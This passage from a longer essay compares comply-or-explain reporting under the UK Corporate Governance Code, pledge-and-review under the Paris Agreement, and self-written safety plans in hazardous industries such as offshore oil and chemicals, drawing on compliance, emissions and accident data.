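Seidl and colleagues conclude that companies use the option to explain more broadly than the committee envisaged. A company that only objects to a provision hasn't told shareholders why it needs an exception, though its objection may be sincere and may even help the code's writers improve the provision. A code that freely accepted such objections would in effect let each company choose its own rules.

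No company in the sample rejected its whole code, although earlier research had described such cases. Patterns of compliance differed significantly between the two countries, and Seidl and colleagues suggest experience, culture and law as possible reasons. The sampled companies were large, and large companies attract more attention when they depart from a code.

### The recent British record

Each year the FRC reviews the annual reports of a new sample of companies, 100 in recent reviews. The earlier figures below come from the FRC's 2024 and 2025 reviews. The latest comes from its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), which announced the first review under the 2024 code.

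| Year of review | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclosing at least one departure | 64 | 73 | 63 | 28 | 25 | 39 |

Pensions explain most of the sharp fall in 2024. The 2018 code asked companies to bring executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. In the sample behind the FRC's 2021 guidance, most companies had not done so for all their executives, and many gave no date for doing so. By 2025 only three companies in the sample reported a departure. This is some of the best evidence that the code can change what companies do as well as what they write, because outsiders can check a contribution rate.

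The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. With samples of this size, the small fall from 28 to 25 could easily be chance. The rise from 25 to 39 is less likely to be, since a difference that large would occur only about one time in thirty if nothing had changed. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and annual reviews of the board's performance. Smaller companies departed slightly more often, so the mix of companies in the sample may also have affected the figures. The FRC welcomed the result as a sign that companies are actively using the code's flexibility, but it could equally mean that practice has weakened or that companies now report departures more honestly.

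The table relies on companies' honesty because it counts only the departures they disclose. In 2021 the FRC reported that several companies in its sample had claimed full compliance despite departing from a provision. One company didn't acknowledge departing from the nine-year limit, although its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years. According to the FRC, far fewer companies were hiding departures in 2024 than a year earlier, but some still were.

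A claim of full compliance also depends on which version of the code a company is using. Grant Thornton found that 69 percent of companies claimed full compliance in 2025, but only 3 percent fully met the revised code. Part of that gap exists because Provision 29, on internal controls, had not yet taken effect.

The FRC described the quality of explanations in 2026 as inconsistent and still in need of improvement. That sounds milder than its 2021 verdict, but its advice to companies has also become milder. In 2021 it expected companies to address all five of its criteria for a good explanation. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) calls them a "helpful checklist" and lets companies decide how far to address each one. It also illustrates poor explanations of Provision 9 with largely the same three extracts as the 2021 version, so the extracts don't show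 whether companies have improved since.

### Why companies moved toward the default

Most listed companies have moved toward the code's default. The least demanding option is to depart from every inconvenient provision and give a stock explanation about the best interests of shareholders. Many more companies would be doing this if they had drifted toward the least effort.

The code has become more demanding, and companies have tended to follow each change within a few years, as they did with directors' contracts and executive pensions. Sarah Hogg, who then chaired the FRC, wrote in the FRC essays that it was still common in 1992 for one person to be both chair and chief executive, and that by 2012 this was highly unusual. But she was judging her own organisation's code, and every listed company faced the same code at the same time, so nobody can say for certain how many would have changed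 without it. The collapses of the American companies Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 also made investors more interested in governance.

Raising the default does nothing about companies that ignore it. Arcot and colleagues found that by 2004 at least 95 percent of companies met the provisions on how many directors should be non-executive and how many of those should be independent. The few that didn't were the most likely to give no explanation. Arcot and colleagues suggested making these provisions a compulsory minimum. The code's writers instead made them stricter but kept them optional, so the companies that had ignored them could continue to do so.

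A tighter code can also take the place of a stronger law. Under Provision 29, boards are expected to declare whether their internal controls are effective. According to Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026), the provision has in effect replaced a formal statement on internal controls that the government had planned to require in a bill it has since abandoned. Of the 100 companies in the FRC's latest sample, 92 reported preparing for the provision. But a board may still decline to make the declaration if it explains why, so the provision is weaker than the proposed law, though stricter than the old code.

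The pressure that shareholders do apply favours compliance over good explanations, partly because reading explanations takes time. Michelle Edkins of the investment firm BlackRock wrote in the FRC essays that her firm held shares in 12,000 companies and had a corporate governance team of 20, which is 600 companies per person. An investor can quickly see that a company complies fully, but has to know something about the business to judge whether an exception is sensible. An investor with 1 percent of the shares also pays for all of that work and receives 1 percent of the benefit.

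BlackRock said that it would normally support a well-explained departure from the code. It also said that its index-tracking funds could not sell shares in a company it disagreed with, and that it favoured standard practice in the longer term. A company that wants to avoid a long conversation with its investors therefore has good reason to comply.

Many investors also take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. The FRC reported in 2024 that companies feared shareholders would vote against them if they departed from the code and explained why, and that proxy advisers and some investors had voting policies based on compliance with the code. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC asked them to make their voting policies more flexible.

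Proxy advisers don't always recommend voting against a company that misses a standard, though. Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) reports that a third of FTSE 250 companies missed a target of 40 percent women on boards. A third of the index is about 80 companies, but Glass Lewis recommended a vote against for this reason in only 18 cases. The target isn't part of the governance code, but the example suggests that an adviser can use judgment when applying a standard.

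No study cited here separates the effects of the code's tightening, investor pressure and the threat of legislation. The tightening best explains which practices changed, because companies changed most where the code's recommendations were new. Investor pressure helps explain why companies that had explained poorly chose to comply rather than explain better.

### Whether compliance made companies better

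In a 2002 McKinsey survey cited by Seidl and colleagues, fund managers said they would pay an average premium of 14 percent for well-governed European and North American companies, and more in emerging markets.

Arcot and colleagues found that companies that complied did not earn significantly higher share returns than those that didn't. But companies that either complied or gave specific reasons for departing returned 5 percent a year more, on average, than companies that departed with general reasons or none. The difference was more than 12 percent a year after adjustment for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. Companies that departed and gave specific reasons did about as well as those that complied.

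Arcot and colleagues think that poor explanations can identify badly governed companies, and that investors had not noticed. Otherwise, investors would have sold those companies' shares and bought the others until most of the difference disappeared. But 12 percent a year is a suspiciously large gap for investors to miss. The calculation didn't allow for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and the results come from a single period of less than six years. Writing a better explanation also might not improve a company, since a careful board may both explain itself and run the business well.

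Compliance rates and share returns don't measure the harm that the Cadbury Committee most wanted to prevent. It believed that a code like its own would have drawn earlier attention to several then-recent frauds and unexpected company failures. Testing that belief would require comparing fraud and failure among similar companies with and without such a code.

### Success, or the death of the option to explain

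A high compliance rate may mean that the code succeeded. On this reading, most of its provisions describe sensible practice, few companies have a good reason to depart from them, and the others eventually adopted them. The decline of the combined chair and chief executive and the change in executive pensions both fit this explanation.

On a less favourable reading, companies comply because explaining has become too risky. The banker David Mayhew called comply-or-explain a "Hobson's choice" in the FRC essays, because of the stigma of explaining. The journalist Anthony Hilton wrote in the same book that markets lost patience with a company that departed from the code for more than two or three years. He thought most companies gave in without being persuaded. Becht proposed dropping "comply" and asking companies only to explain how they are governed.

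The FRC (2026) now accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that companies, investors and advisers have become suspicious of departures from the code, and that companies declare full compliance even when a different arrangement would serve their shareholders better. In such cases, a rising compliance rate would mean worse governance.

Both readings can be right about different provisions. A company can't easily fake having different people as chair and chief executive, so high compliance there reflects a real change, whether or not the board welcomed it. A board can much more easily review its own performance as a formality. In Arcot and colleagues' data, specific explanations were already rare in 1998, only six years after the Cadbury report, so it seems unlikely that companies once made good use of the option to explain and later stopped.

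If fear of a bad reaction from investors has discouraged companies from departing from the code, more tolerance should produce more departures with good reasons. In 2026 the FRC found more departures, but the reasons companies gave still varied in quality. If departures keep rising and the explanations don't improve, it will be hard to tell whether companies are using the flexibility that the FRC welcomes or departing from the code without good reason.

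## National climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own emissions target, whereas British companies share a single governance code even when they depart from it. The countries share the goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They also share a timetable for setting, reporting and renewing their targets. Governments knew in 2015 that their first pledges fell short of the goal, and they relied on the timetable to bring the pledges closer to it with each round.

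### The five-year cycle

A government writes its own nationally determined contribution (NDC), choosing the size of the emissions cut, the year to measure from, and the gases and industries to include. It may also promise a larger cut if other countries help pay for it, which analysts call the conditional part of the pledge. The government then sends the plan to the UN climate secretariat, which enters it in a public registry. The secretariat's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (UNFCCC, 2025) gives the deadline as 9 to 12 months before the annual climate conference (COP), so that others have time to study the plans.

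Every two years, each country must report its emissions and progress. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can then question the country about it. The first reports were due in December 2024. The COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for the November 2026 conference in Antalya, counted 140 reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries at the questioning stage. More than 50 countries had not reported almost two years after the deadline, though the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose.

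Every five years, the parties hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the goal. The first ran from 2021 to 2023 and ended with governments agreeing to move away from fossil fuels. A stocktake doesn't grade individual countries, but each country is supposed to take the results into account in its next NDC. Of the 64 countries in the October 2025 synthesis, 88 percent said the stocktake had informed their plans. Any government can say this, so it is weak evidence that the stocktake led these countries to pledge more.

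### Which parts bind in law

| What the agreement asks of each country | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| Submit an NDC, and a new one every five years | Yes |
| Explain the NDC clearly enough for others to understand it | Yes |
| Pursue domestic measures that aim to achieve it | Yes, as a duty to try |
| Report emissions and progress | Yes, with leeway for poorer countries |
| Make each NDC go beyond the last one and reflect the highest possible ambition | Disputed |
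| Achieve the target | No |
| Stay in the agreement | No; a country may leave on a year's notice |

It is disputed whether each new nationally determined contribution (NDC) must go further than the last, because the treaty says it "will" represent a progression but uses "shall" for its firm duties. *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), by the American climate think tank C2ES, still treats progression as a requirement. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice took a similar view of the treaty's statement that each NDC will reflect a country's highest possible ambition.

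A country that breaks even a firm duty faces little more than embarrassment. If a government hasn't submitted an NDC, the agreement's compliance committee can ask why and help it write one, but may not judge the content. The committee cannot fine anyone. So no official body sends back an NDC for being too weak.

### Negotiated targets under Kyoto

In the Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated emissions limits for developed countries that together came to about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent of that excess. Developing countries, including China, had no limits.

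The Kyoto Protocol's stronger obligations applied to fewer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was on course to miss its target, withdrew before anyone could penalise it. C2ES counted 195 parties to the Paris Agreement in 2025, out of a possible 198. The main benefit of giving up negotiated targets was this near-universal membership.

Negotiation didn't prevent easy targets either. Russia's Kyoto limit was its 1990 emissions level, but its emissions had dropped far below that after the Soviet economy collapsed. It could comply without cutting emissions, an example of the undemanding compliance that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had described in 1996.

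### The first full cycle in numbers

The new plans, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only 64 parties had submitted one. More arrived around the November conference, and countries were still submitting plans a year after the conference.

| Plans submitted by | Parties | Share of world emissions | Projected 2035 emissions, compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
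| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% | 17% lower, for these parties only |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% | 12% lower for these parties; 12% lower for the world |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | About 78% | |
| August 2026 | 154 | 71% | 6% lower for the world |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | | |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. The 17 percent covers countries with less than a third of world emissions, and the UN secretariat warned against drawing global conclusions from this group. The two figures of 12 percent match by coincidence, because the November update of UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) excludes forests and other land use from the figure for the 113 parties but includes them in the figure for the world. Without land use, the world's projected cut was 7 percent.

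The count of parties can also mislead, because the European Union and its 27 members count as 28 parties but share one plan. The 49 parties that submitted new plans between the two 2025 reports therefore submitted only 22 plans. The count for the end of 2025 comes from the UN Development Programme, which noted that Argentina and India were then the only members of the G20 group of large economies without a new plan, and that more than 50 countries had put off their submissions until 2026.

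In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reported on the next UN synthesis, which projected a global cut of 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets. The projection a year earlier had been 12 percent. The drop doesn't show that countries had weakened their pledges, because the United States had left the agreement and the UN no longer counted its target. The secretariat had also replaced many of its own assumptions about missing plans with the actual plans. The American departure also helps explain why the pledges of 154 countries covered barely more of the world's emissions than those of 113 parties had a year earlier.

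The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares pledges with the agreement's goal each year, published a more hopeful figure the same month. Its latest summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), shows the new plans cutting emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. That cut is measured from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. The two UN bodies' projections are similar in tonnes. UNEP's range works out at 50 to 52 billion tonnes in 2035, and the UN secretariat's comes to 51 to 52 billion if its 2019 total is still about 55.6 billion tonnes, as its 2025 update implies.

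Neither estimate is close to what the goal requires. UNEP calculates that emissions in 2035 would have to be 45 percent below the 2025 level to hold peak warming to about 1.7–1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, or 24 percent below to keep warming under 2°C throughout. The Antalya conference didn't close the gap. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on a proposed "pact".

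### How much credit the agreement deserves

The best-known argument that the Paris Agreement works is that forecasts of warming have fallen. C2ES reports that the warming expected by 2100 fell from 3.7–4.8°C in 2015 to 2.6–2.8°C ten years later. The draft decision for Antalya cited a similar fall, from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C, and concluded that the agreement "is working".

The size of the improvement depends on which forecasts are compared. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) puts the starting point at only 3–3.5°C. The present forecast is about 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue their current policies. The fall could be as large as 2.2°C, from the top of C2ES's range to the forecast with pledges met, or as small as 0.2°C, from the bottom of UNEP's range to the forecast for current policies. The forecast for current policies is the better guide to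 what has changed so far, because the other forecast assumes that countries will keep their promises.

The UN secretariat's emissions comparison has a similar weakness. The secretariat contrasts the 12 percent cut in its 2025 update with a rise of 20 to 48 percent, which it describes as the outlook before Paris. The rise comes from three modelled scenarios with little or no climate policy. But many countries already had climate policies in 2015, so some of the difference is due to policies that predate the agreement.

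Cheaper technology explains part of the improvement. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. Germany was subsidising solar panels and China was mass-producing them well before then, and prices would probably have kept falling without the Paris Agreement. But the agreement may have sped up the fall, because a government that has pledged to cut emissions has a reason to build solar farms, and panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Because these effects reinforce one another, nobody can say how much of the improvement each one caused.

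The effect of changes in method is easier to measure, at least for a single year. Between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, the warming forecast if countries meet their pledges fell by 0.3°C, from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. That left about 0.1°C for everything else, and UNEP concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

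Revisions can also raise warming forecasts. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, raised its forecast for current policies from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections. A change of 0.1°C from one year to the next is therefore too small to show whether climate action is strengthening or weakening.

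Paris probably deserves some credit for the improvement since 2015, but less than the headline comparison implies. The slower growth in actual emissions is firmer evidence. They grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. They were still growing, though, and it is too early to tell whether the tiny dip in 2025 means they have peaked.

### Whether each round goes further than the last

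Under the progression rule, each round of pledges is expected to be stronger than the last. The plans did improve in some respects. Among the 64 early parties, the share with an economy-wide target rose from 81 to 89 percent, or about five more countries. Such targets matter because a country that promises to clean up only its power stations can let emissions from its factories grow. UNDP's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action* found economy-wide targets in 75 percent of a larger set of plans. The countries that submit first may be keener on climate action, so the lower figure doesn't mean the share has since dropped.

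The amounts pledged are less encouraging. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, compares what three rounds of pledges imply for carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

| Round of pledges | Implied yearly change in energy emissions |
|---|---|
| First round, 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised round, around the 2021 Glasgow conference | About −1% |
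| New round, to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if countries meet all conditional targets |

The second round of pledges went further than the first, but the third was weaker than the second. The IEA's totals reflect the American withdrawal, which explains some of the reversal but perhaps not all. Climate Action Tracker had already removed the American targets from its 2025 forecast. Its forecast of warming if countries meet all their 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C over the following year, even though many of the new plans arrived in that time.

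The global total also hides large differences between countries. The IEA calculates that the new pledges of advanced economies imply energy emissions falling by 5.5 percent a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6 percent a year. Over eleven years, emissions would fall by 46 percent in advanced economies and rise by 33 percent in developing ones. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that developing economies are neglecting the agreement, which expects less of poorer countries. The 2.6 percent rate is also slightly slower than both their past growth and the growth their previous pledges implied.

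The clearest case of a party lowering its standard is the United States, which gave up its targets when its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Climate Action Tracker estimated that removing them adds 0.06–0.07°C to expected warming. But Canada also withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, so this is a weakness of climate treaties in general, not just of pledge-and-review.

Countries may also leave existing targets unchanged. They can strengthen a pledge at any time, but Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*, a summary by a campaign group, notes that no G20 member had strengthened its target for 2030. A government can satisfy the progression rule by promising more for 2035 without changing its 2030 target.

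Even a steady ratchet could be too slow, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP. In UNEP's 2026 report, the 2035 gap between pledges and the 1.5°C goal shrank from 25 to 16 billion tonnes, but only because UNEP replaced a pathway that was no longer achievable with one that allows more warming. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, stressed that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. If UNEP had published only the gap, readers might have thought the outlook had improved when it had worsened.

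*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch government research institute PBL, compared individual countries' plans with several ways of dividing the remaining emissions among countries. Only five plans fitted any of the divisions for 1.5°C, while almost all fitted at least one for 2°C. But a country can usually find a formula that makes its own share look fair, and if every country uses the formula that suits it best, the shares add up to more emissions than the temperature limit allows.

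### Whether countries keep their pledges

The 2030 targets aren't due yet, so researchers can only forecast who will meet them. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets 2025 update* (2025) examined 25 countries and regions and found nine off track for their unconditional targets: Argentina, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. For each of them, even the lowest emissions projection under current policies was above the target.

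According to Japan Beyond Coal's summary of UNEP's 2025 report, seven G20 members are likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, and nine are either off track or uncertain. This count may overstate how well countries are doing, because Rogelj observes that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway.

Actual emissions are a better test than either list. UNEP found that over the past decade emissions fell in 63 countries, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, and rose in 124, by a total of 7.2 billion. Many of the 124 are poor countries whose pledges allow their emissions to grow, so some may be keeping their pledges in full.

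### Experiments on pledging and reviewing

The Paris record can't show what review adds, because nobody can observe the same governments pledging without it. Experimenters can compare pledging with and without review in a laboratory, using a public-goods game in which each player decides how much to pay for something that benefits everyone.

Suppose five players have 20 tokens each, and each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token anyone puts into a common pot. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 40 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes. But a player who contributes one token gets only 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the other four gain 1.6 between them. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

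Letting the players announce pledges first doesn't change this, because they can pledge 20 tokens and contribute nothing. Review might change it if players dislike disapproval. Suppose disapproval makes each token a player pledges but doesn't contribute feel like a loss of *s* tokens. The player will then keep a pledge if *s* is greater than 0.6. But a player who expects disapproval can also avoid it by pledging less. If the others criticise low pledges instead of broken ones, the easiest response is to pledge a lot and not contribute.

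The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of reviewing pledges in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players made pledges before contributing to a public good, some in groups with a review and others in groups without one. Review led players to announce higher targets and pledges, but it had little effect on what they contributed. This suggests that players cared enough about their reputation to raise their pledges, which were free, but not enough to give up much more money.

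Review could work better or worse among governments than among laboratory players. Governments deal with one another for decades, and voters or courts at home may hold them to a pledge. But cutting emissions costs far more than a few tokens, and the politicians who make a pledge have often left office by the time it falls due. Although the experiment can't establish how much review achieves among countries, it does show that higher pledges under review are poor evidence of greater effort. That is a good reason to discount the number of new NDCs and the promises in them until emissions respond.

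### An easy target beaten and a hard one missed

Suppose three countries would each emit 90 units in 2030 without new policies. The first sets an easy target and beats it, the second sets a hard target and narrowly misses it, and the third sets an even harder target and does nothing to meet it.

| | Easy target, beaten | Hard target, narrowly missed | Hard target, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95 | 60 | 30 |
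| Actual emissions | 88 | 63 | 90 |
| Result against the target | 7 better | 3 worse | 60 worse |
| Reduction due to new policies | 2 | 27 | 0 |

The second country did by far the most for the climate, but a reviewer who looks only at compliance would favor the first, and one who looks only at ambition would favor the third. Britain may resemble the second country. It pledged to cut emissions to 68 percent below their 1990 level by 2030 and has already cut them roughly in half, but NewClimate Institute lists it as off track.

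The law might also favour the second country. Since no country has a legal duty to achieve its target, the narrow miss is not a breach if the government made its best efforts. Setting the easy target of 95 could breach the duty of highest possible ambition, as the International Court of Justice interprets it. But a court would first have to establish that the country could have done better, and that country's own government has the most information about this.

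The progression rule, however, works against the second country because it compares a new target with the old target, not with actual emissions. The first country can pledge 94 next time and claim progress, although it already emits only 88. The second, which emits 63, has to pledge less than 60. A government that foresees this has a reason to set a weak first target that it can easily improve on later, much as a utility might hide its savings from a regulator that will use them to set a lower price.

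Penalties for missing a target would encourage countries to set easier ones. Suppose the second country's policies will leave its emissions somewhere between 58 and 68, depending on the weather and the economy. If there is no penalty, it might as well pledge an ambitious 60. A large penalty would lead it to pledge 68 to be safe, which weakens the pledge without changing the policies. Companies that publish their own safety goals have the same reason to set cautious ones.

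Where a country's target is weaker than what its current policies would deliver, Climate Action Tracker uses the policies instead in its forecast that assumes countries meet their targets, so the first country gets no credit for its pledge of 95. The third country's pledge of 30 would still make this forecast too optimistic, but Climate Action Tracker's separate forecast for current policies would show that country's emissions as 90.

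All of this depends on a credible estimate of what a country would have emitted anyway. Ofgem and Ofwat needed the same kind of estimate for their menus, and companies had reason to inflate it. Countries can inflate theirs too, because most emerging and developing economies, according to the IEA, pledge cuts against a baseline of faster growth. If a government forecasts emissions of 150 and promises to stay 20 percent below that, it may emit 120. If emissions were actually heading for 115, it can relax its policies and still keep its promise.

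Nigeria recently stopped defining its target relative to a government forecast of emissions. It now pledges to bring emissions 32.2 percent below their 2018 level by 2035, so outsiders can check the result against a past year. They still need their own forecast to judge whether the target was hard to meet.

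## Self-written safety plans in hazardous industries

No instrument measures a chemical plant's chance of exploding, whereas anyone will be able to compare Nigeria's emissions in 2035 with those of 2018. Regulators of hazardous industries have therefore often told firms to find their own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. AI companies' safety frameworks follow the same idea.

Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation. It applies when a firm is planning, earlier than a technology rule, which tells the firm what equipment to use or what steps to follow.

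The United States adopted such a rule for chemical plants in 1992, eight years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For each process that uses a listed chemical, a firm must work out what could go wrong, write operating procedures and certify them every year. It must also audit its own compliance every three years. The rule covers more than 25,000 sites.

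*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains that such rules prescribe a means, the management system, for handling the firm's risk as a whole. They don't set a result that the firm has to reach, so it is wrong to call them performance-based, as people often do.

### When planning rules beat the alternatives

Coglianese and Lazer's answer depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure results and how much firms resemble one another.

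| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | A technology rule or a performance standard | A performance standard |
| **Results are costly to measure** | A technology rule | Management-based regulation |

Food processing belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Inspectors can't see or smell most microbes, and meat sometimes has to leave the factory before the laboratory results arrive. American regulators observed that even among juice makers, no two use the same ingredients, techniques and buildings.

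These conditions show only that the other kinds of rule will work badly. The regulator still has to judge whether a plan is any good and whether the firm follows it. Coglianese and Lazer concede that this may be hard for the same reasons that made the other rules impractical. A regulator that doesn't know enough about a factory to prescribe its equipment may not know enough to spot a hazard missing from its plan.

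### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version, called enforced self-regulation, in 1982 and developed it with the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The firm writes its own rules, and the regulator either approves them or sends them back for being too weak. The state can then punish the firm for breaking the approved rules as if they were public law.

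Management-based regulation is the broader category because it does not always require the regulator to approve the plan, or even the firm to carry it out. Canada and the United States both require fish processors to write hygiene plans, for example, but only Canada approves each plan before use. American inspectors read the plans later, during visits. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this to the American agency lacking the money for enough staff to approve every plan in advance.

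### The British offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform's system of written permits should have prevented this, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff often didn't follow it. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before, and Cullen considered their inspections superficial.

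In 1990 Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case, a document that explains how a major accident could happen on an installation and why the operator's precautions are sufficient. The government made this a legal duty in 1992 and has revised the rules twice since.

The operator has to describe the installation and its management system, identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, and explain how people would take shelter and escape. It must also show that it has reduced the risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable. In British law this means taking every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

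Much depends on the operator's own estimates. Suppose a blast wall costs £3 million, lasts 20 years and halves the chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year without the wall, the wall would save half a life on average over the 20 years. At £2 million per life, the benefit is £1 million. A cost three times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the operator should probably build the wall. If the operator instead estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to £100,000, a thirtieth of the cost, and the operator can easily justify leaving the wall out.

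The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides whether to accept the safety case, a task it now shares with the government's offshore environmental regulator. The installation may not operate without acceptance, so a refusal costs an operator far more than a typical fine and gives it a strong reason to answer the regulator's objections. Under an ordinary rule, by contrast, a platform keeps running until an inspector finds something wrong.

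Once its safety case is accepted, the operator must follow the procedures in it, and failing to do so can be a criminal offence. The operator must also review the case at least every five years, get fresh acceptance for major changes, and have independent specialists examine safety-critical equipment. The design is close to enforced self-regulation, although acceptance doesn't certify that a platform is safe, and the operator remains responsible if it isn't.

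British waters have not had another accident on the scale of Piper Alpha. Operators have reported fewer large oil and gas leaks since the HSE began collecting figures in 1992, but Britain now produces much less oil and gas. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found wide differences in how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment, even though every installation needed an accepted safety case. In March 2012 a well at the Elgin platform started leaking gas and continued for about seven weeks. All 238 people got off safely and the gas never caught fire, which may have been due to good preparation, luck or both.

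None of this isolates the effect of the safety case. Every operator came under the new rules at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. The government also moved offshore safety from the energy department, which had an interest in production, to the HSE, and that change alone might have made platforms safer.

### Pollution plans in 14 American states

Researchers can make a better comparison where only some places adopt a planning law. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals and to report publicly on their progress. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories across the country to test whether those under these laws did better than the rest.

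Factories under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by 30 percent more than other factories, according to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the project that included Bennear's research. These factories were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The advantage seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law, which would make sense if the plans mainly turned up cheap savings that factories could make only once.

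Massachusetts doesn't require firms to carry out these plans, but about 80 percent of sites in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm needs no penalty to adopt measures that pay for themselves, so it may only need prompting to look for them.

Part of the reported fall in pollution may not be real. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose it releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals, then cuts its use of one to just below the threshold. Its reported releases drop by half, even though its actual releases may have barely changed. Stavins and Miller estimate that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Comparing states removes some of the distortion, since factories everywhere face the same federal thresholds,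 but a planning law may give factories an extra reason to drop below them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. An accident at one company could therefore damage them all. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

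In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using emissions data from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and judged each plant against others of its size and sector. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

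Members improved no faster than non-members. In one model, non-members' annual emission cuts were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' cuts grew by less than 2 points. In some models, members also fell behind others in their sector, but that result isn't statistically significant once the analysis allows for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

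*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) was more critical, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year at the time.

But the same two economists found that the programme made plants safer. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. Using a simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 member plants.

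The larger estimate needs caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate therefore depends on a calculation that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the non-members' rate. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant.

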